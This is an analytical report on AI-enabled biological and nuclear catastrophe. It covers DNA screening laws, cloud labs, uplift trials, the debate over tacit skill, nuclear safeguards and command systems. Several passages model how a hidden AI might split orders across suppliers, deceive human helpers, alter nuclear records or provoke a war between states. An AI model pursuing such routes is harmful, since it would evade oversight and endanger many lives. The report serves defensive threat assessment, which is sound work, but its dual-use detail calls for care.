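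A bill now before Congress, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require makers of synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Companies would face audits, with fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

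The bill was still listed as "introduced" in May, with no committee vote recorded. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that a Senate package on pandemic preparedness included a similar screening measure in 2023, but Congress did not pass the package that year.

A law might affect the biggest suppliers less than the rest. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the bill, says that many leading American firms already follow the standards it would set. When screening is voluntary, each company decides whether it is worth the cost, and a company that takes it seriously has to pay for specialists that a less careful competitor does without.

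Britain also relies on voluntary screening, under guidance that the government published in 2024. Separately, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 sets compulsory conditions for laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins, and for users of related synthetic DNA. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reported in January that the British government had said it would consider making screening mandatory, and that the European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree to that law before it can be enacted.

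The rules cover cloud laboratories in less detail. Operators largely decide for themselves whether and how to review customers' experiments, though general laws on dangerous pathogens still apply to them. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) examines the difficulties that cloud laboratories create for export controls. Governments designed those controls mainly for goods and technical knowledge that leave a country, but a foreign customer can use a cloud laboratory's equipment without it leaving the country.

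Harvard's Belfer Center has published recommendations that go beyond current law, including universal screening of private-sector orders, federal licensing of laboratories and mandatory reports when a customer fails a check. The reports could help a great deal against an AI that keeps trying to order supplies, because a company that refuses one order may think it was a misunderstanding if it can't see the other refusals.

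### Whether automation hides the work or exposes it

People worry that automated laboratories could remove the need for skilled laboratory workers. Turner writes that these laboratories can reduce the practical expertise and tacit knowledge their users need, though human experts still support the system.

The main reply to worries about laboratory automation is that it concentrates work in a few places that people can watch. A cloud laboratory records every instruction, while a traditional laboratory may leave little trace of an experiment except a notebook. A government could also supervise the three main cloud laboratory companies more easily than thousands of private laboratories, and could require each company to check its customers and keep the records.

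But records help only if somebody understands them. A reviewer couldn't learn much from reading AutoDNA's 11,382 hardware operations, since nearly all of them would be ordinary steps such as moving a liquid. The reviewer would need to see the plan and judge its purpose, preferably before the work began. Automation also removes some of the technicians who might question a strange procedure or mention it to a colleague.

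For now, an AI would struggle to get laboratory work done, because few laboratories are open to outsiders, their staff talk to new customers, and much biology is still done by hand. Stanford researchers reported in August that they had used AI to create new viruses that infect bacteria, but Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) noted that such work still involved "a huge amount of manual lab work", which is a barrier to anyone seeking a weapon.

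How well this danger can be controlled depends on how widely capable laboratory automation spreads. If general-purpose automated laboratories remain expensive and only a handful of operators run them, good checks at those sites could cover most of the danger. If they become cheap enough for any small company to own, there will be no small set of sites to monitor. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* expects AI to push towards the second outcome, arguing that it may increase the number of hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories working with dangerous materials at the edge of normal supervision. GovAI is mainly concerned with accidents, but the same change would help an AI looking for somewhere to work unnoticed.

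There are already small signs that laboratory automation is spreading to more sites. Strateos has moved from running its own laboratories to equipping its clients' sites. A basic liquid-handling robot costs about $16,000, and an AI can control one with open-source software. But such a robot is far from a small AutoDNA, because it works with only a limited range of other instruments, and its owner still needs biological knowledge and has to deal with hardware problems.

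It would therefore be useful to track how many laboratories can do varied work on living cells with little human help, how much it costs to set up another, and what share of them screen experiments. An increase in their number would matter much less if the share that screen experiments also rose. The standard interfaces that Zou wants would make new laboratories easier to build, but they would also give governments and manufacturers a common place to add screening.

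### RAND's proposals for layered safeguards

RAND worked throughout 2026 on which safeguards to choose. In January it brought together 22 people, including AI researchers and biosecurity experts, and *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) turned their ideas into a set of measures with outline plans for carrying them out. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, matched possible measures to the steps someone might take to create a biological threat with AI. Its seven priorities include enforcing protections on materials and equipment.

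RAND published a fuller roadmap in August, with Steph Guerra as lead author. It proposes nine measures. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* lists their four aims as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attacks. Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast.

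According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the roadmap considers only attacks about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. It sorts attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose science nearly matches America's. The weakest attackers are the easiest to block by controlling information and materials. A state can get around most of these controls, but it has more to lose and is easier to deter.

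*Newly created viruses are a warning*, an article by Guerra in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explains why several layers of protection are needed. Screening and limits on access to AI models would create obstacles at two important points, but neither is foolproof, so Guerra also wants an early-warning system for new pathogens.

If three safeguards each stop 60 percent of attempts and fail independently, only 6.4 percent of attempts (0.4³) get past all three. But if the same cover story satisfies everyone who asks, the second and third safeguards add little. For example, a supplier, a laboratory and a bank that all rely on the same company registration are in effect making a single check. Safeguards that check different things, such as a person's identity, the purpose of an experiment and unusual patterns of purchases, are less likely to fail together.

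RAND's proposal to pool warning signs would help with this. AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies each see small oddities that mean little alone but could reveal a pattern when combined. This may be the part of RAND's roadmap that applies best to an AI acting on its own. Such an AI could not do the physical work itself, so it would have to use several suppliers and services, and each would see part of what it was doing.

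Deterrence carries over less well to an AI. A government can threaten to retaliate against a state, but an AI in hiding has no territory, and it may not care about being shut down if copies exist elsewhere. Preparedness might still deter it. RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, an idea Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) named in the title of their Harvard report, *Deterrence by Resilience*. An attacker gains less from releasing a disease if doctors can detect it early and treat it quickly. An AI that planned carefully would take this into account, and if it attacked anyway, the same preparations would save lives.

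According to ScholarPeer, the hardest of RAND's nine measures would take more than four years to put in place, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. Synthesis screening is among the quicker measures to extend, because many of the largest companies already do it. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) argues that imperfect safeguards reduce the overall risk when companies and countries adopt them broadly and consistently, and recommends making it easier for new participants to join. That means helping small suppliers, and suppliers in poorer countries, afford the software and specialists that the leading firms already have.

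## How much hands-on skill limits biological weapons

Even if an AI found a laboratory that would accept its work and suppliers that would fill its orders, its experiments would still have to succeed. Biosecurity experts have often found this reassuring because so much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge. Whether they should be reassured depends on which skills a weapon needs and how quickly people can learn them.

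### What past programmes achieved

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, makes the fullest historical case for this barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked on biological weapons for the United States and the Soviet Union. She concluded that the results rarely matched the investment, and that expertise was harder to get than materials or equipment. The table gives the book's figures for five programmes, whose costs are only roughly comparable because they ran in different decades.

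| Programme | Length | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Working weapons, but no finished ones from two decades of work on engineered agents |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
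| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the closest of the five to an AI in hiding, because it worked in secret without a government behind it. It had money and members with graduate degrees in science, and it clearly wanted to kill people. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground, but with a chemical weapon, not a biological one. This is only one case, and the sect was badly run, so it is weak evidence about what a better organised group could do.

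The Soviet programme was costly and employed thousands of people. A lack of skill slowed it for years but did not stop it. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) point out in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a discussion of the book by other scholars, that the programme built up enormous stockpiles despite its inefficiency.

One transfer within the Soviet programme shows what caused such delays. Scientists at a Russian institute designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the factory's staff could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years, so it took five years in total to achieve production.

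Even leading scientists needed years to learn weapons work. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes a Soviet institute that recruited excellent virologists in the 1970s. Experienced weapons scientists from another site taught them, and they still took about five years to learn. Veterans of the American weapons program, who had started without teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley they had needed about twenty.

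She also tells a story from physics about what written instructions leave out. During the Cold War, Soviet researchers reported such good measurements of sapphire's quality that Western scientists suspected they had made them up. The method involved hanging the crystal from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the researchers visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts that he greased the thread with oil from his own skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists practised for about a year before they could match his results.

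Part of that knowledge can be stated in a sentence, and good advice could have supplied it. Advice might also have shortened the year of practice, but someone would still have had to practise. In 2016, Eden and colleagues asked whether the argument about tacit knowledge would still hold with new gene-editing tools, and how anyone would know. The same question applies to AI, and researchers have since begun to test it.

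### Writing a protocol

In uplift trials so far, AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory.

The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a piece of virology work, compared with people who had only the internet. The uncertainty range was 2.8 to 7.9. The chance of success rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 54 percent of the AI group would have done so, or 2.7 times the share.

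The institute also tested some protocols written by the models and found that they worked in a laboratory. But instructions that work for a trained scientist may not work for a novice.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similarly large effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI also had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

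The models often did even better at planning and calculation when they worked without the novices. Zhang and colleagues think the novices weren't using the models as well as they could. A novice may ask the wrong question, or replace a correct answer with a worse one.

Earlier models had helped less. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024, one with 30 experts, that found no significant uplift. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The trials used different tests, so their results can't be compared precisely, but it seems clear that models became much more useful for planning within about a year.

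### Carrying one out

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the help LLMs give novices carried over to a real laboratory. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest of its kind in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that stood in for a longer piece of virology. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

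The researchers assigned 76 people at random to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Three of the five tasks were the core of the work. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people with only the internet (6.6 percent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no evidence that AI helped novices finish the core tasks.

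AI did seem to help participants get further. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. On one core task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

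Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the novices' chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it, but it probably did not triple it. The upper bound applies to a typical task and mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

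The trial could also have missed a real effect of AI on completing the core tasks, because so few people in either group completed them. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

Experts and skilled forecasters had expected novices to do better, predicting that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. In a post for METR, one of the trial's authors says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. People who have a skill seem to forget how hard it was to learn. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says former weapons scientists told her that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon, then changed their minds as they talked her through the stages one by one.

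The trial was easier than a real project in that the laboratory was already equipped, the tasks were separate and simplified, and nobody had to obtain supplies. It was harder in that the participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and their 39 sessions gave them only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

Smaller laboratory trials are largely inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a pilot with ten people, whose results tended to favour AI, and an Anthropic trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. The AI Security Institute reports that novices in its own studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gave no figures, and more motivated participants may have used the model more and also worked harder in other ways. In the larger trial,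 people who used AI more were no more successful on the one task for which Hong and colleagues checked this.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

The models in the trial beat experts on written tests but failed to help novices finish, partly because they frequently gave incorrect advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports this finding from a study of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. The trial therefore does not prove that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, since a lack of it was not the only thing holding the novices back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

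Hong and colleagues had noticed the problem themselves. On one task, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. A beginner had little chance of spotting errors that an expert might have caught.

If bad advice caused many of the failures, newer models should already be more useful than those in the trial. But the internet group did not rely on the models' advice, and 93 percent of its members also failed to finish. They may have lacked correct information or practice, and a 2026 model could supply only the information. A new trial with current models could help show which was missing, but there seems to be no published trial of similar size.

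It is hard to run such trials fast enough to keep up with AI. According to the METR post, companies released four new leading models while this trial was running. The post's author wants at least two large trials a year, and says the main obstacle is finding good staff rather than the cost, which was $1.9 million for this trial.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This suggests that people can pick up some tacit knowledge by watching a demonstration, without a personal mentor, and that written advice was the wrong form of help for some problems. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the best models beat experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from pictures by mid-2025, but 40 percent of the trial's AI group never showed a model a picture.

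### Which skills each side means

The most direct attack on the idea of a tacit-knowledge barrier comes from SecureBio. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. Treating them all as one makes the barrier look higher than it is. They estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
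|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but say that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things. Some teenagers have done such work at home.

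RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey made a related argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They pointed to people who had done difficult technical work without formal training, including a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011. This comparison is weaker because living organisms behave less predictably than chemicals.

The student numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of those students had teachers and no need to hide their work. The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence on learning without a teacher. More than half of the internet group succeeded at a core task that the researchers had expected to be hard because it relied on tacit knowledge. This supports Jia and colleagues on the basic skills. Jia and colleagues also estimate that learning to carry out a whole procedure takes weeks to months.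 That fits the low number of participants who completed all three core tasks, since they had the equivalent of four full-time weeks.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, on the other side, that a novice cannot judge whether an AI's advice is right, and that even perfect instructions do not give anyone the skill to follow them or adapt them to a different laboratory. Teams and organisations also hold knowledge that no single member has. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* likewise stresses muscle memory and trained senses, which people learn through hands-on mentorship, not by reading.

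Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects more broadly that most assessments stop too early, because an organism in a laboratory is not yet a weapon. The later stages need other kinds of expertise, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the earlier work. Both the American and the Soviet programmes had contamination problems that they sometimes could not solve. An uplift trial that ends with a laboratory result cannot measure how well people would handle these later stages.

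The two sides agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Jia and colleagues take hands-on skill to mean the ability to follow a documented procedure and spot common mistakes, which they think a determined beginner can learn in weeks or months. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes it to mean everything needed to turn a procedure into a working weapon at a new site, including judgement and teamwork. Both sides think expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker would need it.

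How much hands-on skill matters depends on the weapon, and researchers have good reason not to publish a detailed answer. The historical record supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument for the weapons that armies wanted, which had to survive storage and work reliably. It is a less certain guide to an attacker with lower standards. Nine of the 153 novices in the trial completed the core tasks without a teacher, so inexperience makes failure likely but does not rule out success.

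### How developers judge their newest models

AI companies have to decide how dangerous a model is before they release it, often within days or a few weeks, so they rely mostly on written tests and planning exercises. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning exercise that compared how much the company's new model and an existing one, Kimi K3, helped novices plan a biological weapon. The comparison was meant to show how much releasing the new model would add to the existing risk.

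Reflection acknowledges that the exercise was small and that the result was not statistically significant. It also acknowledges that the exercise could not measure tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, or access to materials and equipment, because nobody tried out the plans. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for new kinds. In September 2026 the company was already treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, the most powerful of its new models, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning before a sudden jump in ability.

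The thresholds correspond roughly to the two ends of SecureBio's list of skills. Someone copying a known weapon may be able to look up the common failures, while someone making a new one would run into failures that nobody has documented. Anthropic's judgement is therefore somewhat reassuring about the hardest work, but much less so about the simpler work that worries Jia and colleagues.

Experts may get more from a model than novices do, because they can ask better questions and notice mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with PhD biologists. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological attack, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable. There seems to be no published trial of how much AI helps experts in the laboratory. According to the METR post, such studies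 would be substantially harder to run than novice trials, but researchers should start piloting them now.

### An expert with no hands

A novice trial measures both how much the model knows and how well a beginner can draw on that knowledge and act on it. An AI acting on its own would not need a beginner to ask it the right questions, so the uplift figures may understate what it could do on a computer. The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests this, since models in it beat assisted novices. It is better to compare such an AI with an expert than with a novice.

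For lab work, the trial by Hong and colleagues is most relevant to an AI that had to rely on untrained helpers. Even then the match is imperfect, because the novices in the trial decided when to consult a model and what to tell it, and many never used it to look at a problem. An AI in charge of the project could decide what to ask its helpers and when to check their work. Nobody seems to have published a trial of that arrangement, which might produce better results than the 5.2 percent in Hong's trial.

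Secrecy would make the AI's task harder because, unlike the participants in the trial, helpers it deceived would not know what they were trying to achieve. In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secret programmes suffer especially badly because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge. Rules against talking to colleagues keep staff from learning from one another's mistakes.

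An AI could get around part of that problem by keeping a complete record of what every helper reported and using it to advise the others, even if they never met. Unlike a human team, it wouldn't lose that knowledge when members left. But the record would contain only what the helpers noticed and could put into words or pictures, and detailed documents weren't enough for the staff of the Soviet factory in Kazakhstan.

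An AI also could not make people learn hands-on skills as fast as software can learn. Teaching its helpers the basic skills might take only a few weeks or months, but if they needed judgement that takes years to develop, the project would have to stay hidden for years. At the illustrative 2 percent monthly risk of discovery used earlier, the chance of exposure would be about 6 percent over three months of training and about 70 percent over five years.

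## Nuclear weapons, from material to existing arsenals

The need for hands-on skill is less of a barrier to nuclear weapons than to biological ones. Building a nuclear weapon first requires fissile material, which no amount of skill can replace. An AI could avoid this problem by taking control of a weapon a state has already built. It could also try to start a war in which states used their existing weapons.

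### Why fissile material is the limit

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb did not expect secrecy to stop others from building one. The nuclear policy researcher Ankit Panda writes in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that they understood this even before the first test in July 1945. They expected the physics to become widely known, and although some of the engineering was complicated, they saw no particular reason why a determined state would fail at it.

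An American experiment later supported them. From 1964 to 1967, Lawrence Livermore tested whether newly qualified physicists could design a bomb without using secrets. The test became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country would be next to get nuclear weapons. The physicists put in about three person-years of work. Weapons scientists helped by telling them how experiments they described on paper would have turned out. But the physicists used the libraries and computers of the 1960s, and much more information is public now. Since lack of design knowledge was not the main barrier even then, an AI that knew far more would still face most of the difficulty.

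The physicists did not have to find any fissile material. Panda notes that only two isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight) are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, one of uranium and one of plutonium. A bomb designer who can't get either has almost no substitute, so governments can do a lot to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling these two materials.

Making either material takes heavy industry. The Federation of American Scientists puts the Manhattan Project's total cost at less than $50 billion, apparently in today's money. More than 80 percent of the project's spending went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium. One building at Oak Ridge was among the largest in the world. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received about 4 percent, so an AI that had done all of its work for free would have saved the project very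 little money.

South Africa built six bombs by 1989 with far fewer resources. The organisation that made them never had more than a few hundred people working on weapons. But South Africa started building its uranium enrichment plant in the early 1970s and had no weapons-grade uranium until 1978. Other countries also knew about much of this work. The prime minister had announced the enrichment work in 1970, calling it peaceful, and in 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a site in the Kalahari desert where South Africa was preparing a nuclear test. South Africa abandoned the test under pressure from foreign governments.

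A small team can therefore make the bomb if a government supplies the material. An AI in hiding would have no government support, and it could not disguise an enrichment plant as an ordinary business, because the few companies that enrich uranium are licensed and inspected.

A superintelligence might invent a way to produce the material with less equipment and without attracting as much attention. This would lower the barrier far more than any improvement in bomb design. Governments have been working on better production methods for eighty years, and modern plants are smaller and use much less electricity than those of the 1940s. The AI would still have to build its equipment, get it to work and find uranium, and governments watch for unusual purchases in this field.

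An AI might try to steal material rather than make it, because states hold well over a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Since the early 1990s, police in several countries have seized stolen weapons-usable material about twenty times. All the known seizures were too small for a bomb, and insiders seem to have been responsible for most of the thefts. An AI could not carry anything out of a store itself, so it would have to recruit someone inside, probably at more than one site.

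### How inspectors look for missing material

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire them. They also have to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check it. The inspectors work rather like auditors. For each site and period, they calculate

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

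If records and measurements were perfect, material would be missing from the accounts only if someone had taken it. Real measurements have errors, which matter most at large plants. Suppose a plant handles 10,000 units of material a year and measures it to within 1 percent, or 100 units. If 50 units were missing, no one could tell from the accounts alone whether they had been stolen or mismeasured. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, and its inspectors take their own measurements and samples.

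An AI that broke into a plant's computers could change its records of nuclear material, but inspectors could still measure the material itself. If someone had removed some, the altered records would have to agree with the seals, the cameras and the inspectors' own results to hide it.

In 1992, IAEA inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea later expelled the inspectors and tested nuclear bombs. Inspectors had detected the false declaration, but other governments could not make North Korea stop its weapons programme. Governments would find it easier to stop an AI that had no territory or army, provided they could find its plant.

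Inspectors also missed a whole weapons programme in Iraq, which carried on secret work before the 1991 Gulf War while they visited the sites it had declared. Thousands of people worked on the programme for about a decade without producing enough material for a bomb. The IAEA then drew up stronger rules that give inspectors more information and access to more places, but some countries have not accepted them. The agency also doesn't inspect the military stocks of the main nuclear powers, so those countries have to guard that material themselves.

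Panda gives an example of how slowly people may accept a warning. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether the traces came from a weapon. Well after 1949, President Truman seems to have still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Officials who found signs of an enrichment plant with no known owner might also argue for a long time about what it was.

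### From an order to a launch

Taking over a finished weapon would spare an AI all of this industry, but it would have to deal with nuclear command and control. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives five functions of the American system:

- detecting an attack and working out what it is;
- planning how nuclear forces might be used;
- putting the president in touch with advisers;
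- receiving the president's orders and carrying them out;
- managing the forces from day to day.

Hays describes two principles behind the system, which American officials call the "always/never rule". The forces must always be able to use the weapons as the president orders, and nobody must ever be able to use them without such an order. These principles conflict. Designers add more command posts and more ways to send messages so that an order gets through after an attack, but they also add codes, locks and checks to prevent an unauthorised launch.

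Several groups of people must act before a warning leads to a launch. When sensors detect a possible attack, officers first judge whether it is real. The president then confers with advisers and decides what to do. If the president orders a strike, officers confirm who gave the order and send it to the forces as a coded message. The crews who receive it check that it is genuine, and more than one person must act to launch a weapon. Many American weapons also have locks to prevent anyone from arming them without authorisation.

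To cause a launch, an AI that had broken into one of these computers would still need an order that the crews accepted as genuine, and the crews would have to carry it out. This fits RAND's finding that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons.

The system's own equipment has sometimes given its operators false warnings. In 1979 a training tape made American computers show a nonexistent Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip had a similar effect. Both incidents put nuclear forces on higher alert, but officers worked out that the warnings were false. The United States now wants two kinds of sensor that depend on different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites, to confirm an attack. Checks by people and by independent sensors worked in both cases, but nobody was trying to deceive either the people or the sensors.

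An AI that could not forge an order might still try to influence people who work with nuclear weapons. The United States vets these people, but Panda writes that the vetting programme has had lapses. He thinks it should also cover how they interact with AI, given public reports of conversations with AI systems that changed users' behaviour. However, the AI would need to win over several people, and anyone it failed to persuade could report it.

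Nearly everything public about these checks comes from the United States, and some other countries' checks may be weaker. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, describes how Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system that would launch a retaliatory strike if they were killed. Although they badly feared a surprise attack, they decided against it and built a system that left the final decision to a few very junior officers in a bunker.

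### Old equipment and new connections

American nuclear command systems are hard to attack remotely partly because they are old, and an intruder can't easily reach devices that weren't designed to join a network. Hays writes that many of the main components use old or analogue technology, which makes them less exposed to some modern forms of hacking.

This protection is weakening because the United States is replacing the old equipment. Hays expects digital systems to be faster and easier to connect, but warns that joining old parts to new ones creates weaknesses where they meet. Responsibility for the work is also divided among several organisations, which makes the whole system harder to secure. In *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation in California, writes that other nuclear states are also updating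 their command systems, giving attackers more digital equipment to target.

The networks around nuclear command systems may be a bigger worry than the core systems themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) counts more than 100 separate nuclear command systems in the US Air Force alone. A "staggering number" of other sensors, networks and weapons systems feed into them or could. Shanahan, a retired general, thinks leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. A mistake in an ordinary intelligence system could pass through several others before it reached someone advising the president.

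Experts disagree about whether AI is already in nuclear command systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into them. But Reiner says that the United States has used AI in them before, and people at a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026 said that it was already in some components. They may disagree partly because "AI" can mean anything from decades-old automation to a modern language model. People at the meeting complained about this ambiguity and asked others to specify which system they meant, what it did and what humans still controlled.

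They also thought the danger depended heavily on how the AI was used. AI that predicts when a part will need repair is much less worrying than AI that advises on whether to launch. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with the safer uses and requiring new tests and fresh approval before a tool moves to a more sensitive job. It also wants tests of whether an opponent could manipulate the AI, because ordinary software checks might miss this.

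The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed country to hold regular independent reviews of its weapons and the systems around them. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, argues that older reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that testers could check it adequately. AI may break both assumptions. Williams also notes that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand AI.

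Hays and Shanahan both wrote before AI models beat Britain's hardest test network in late 2026, so the connections they describe are probably more dangerous now. But getting into a connected network would not give an AI the authority to launch anything. It would more likely let the AI read messages, disrupt equipment or show people false information. For the American arsenal, the public evidence suggests that an AI could not currently launch a weapon remotely without human help. That judgement could change if modernisation removed some of the human steps, and there is much less evidence about the other nuclear states.

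### Starting a war between other states

An AI would not need a weapon of its own if it could get states to use theirs. Nuclear strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately causes a war between two nuclear-armed states or makes an existing crisis worse. They have usually imagined the third party as a small nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group with something to gain.

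Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, claims that the third party could be an AI. This AI would earn or steal enough money to pay for its own computing, so nobody could stop it by switching off a known set of machines. It might cause a crisis by misleading governments or paying people to provoke them, without accessing any nuclear system. Panda thinks such AIs are getting closer and calls the danger "a plausible near-term problem", though he accepts that the plausibility of each of his examples is debatable.

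Panda suggests that the AI might cause a crisis without wanting a nuclear war, while pursuing an ordinary goal such as more computing power. It might also see an advantage in a dispute between two governments that were both trying to regulate it. Even if one government discovered the AI's part in the crisis, it might wrongly conclude that the other was controlling the AI.

South Africa's nuclear strategy is a partial precedent for what Panda describes. The country planned to reveal its bombs if it came under serious threat, hoping that Western countries would then come to its aid. Like a catalytic actor, it was counting on a crisis to make more powerful states act, though it never had to try the plan.

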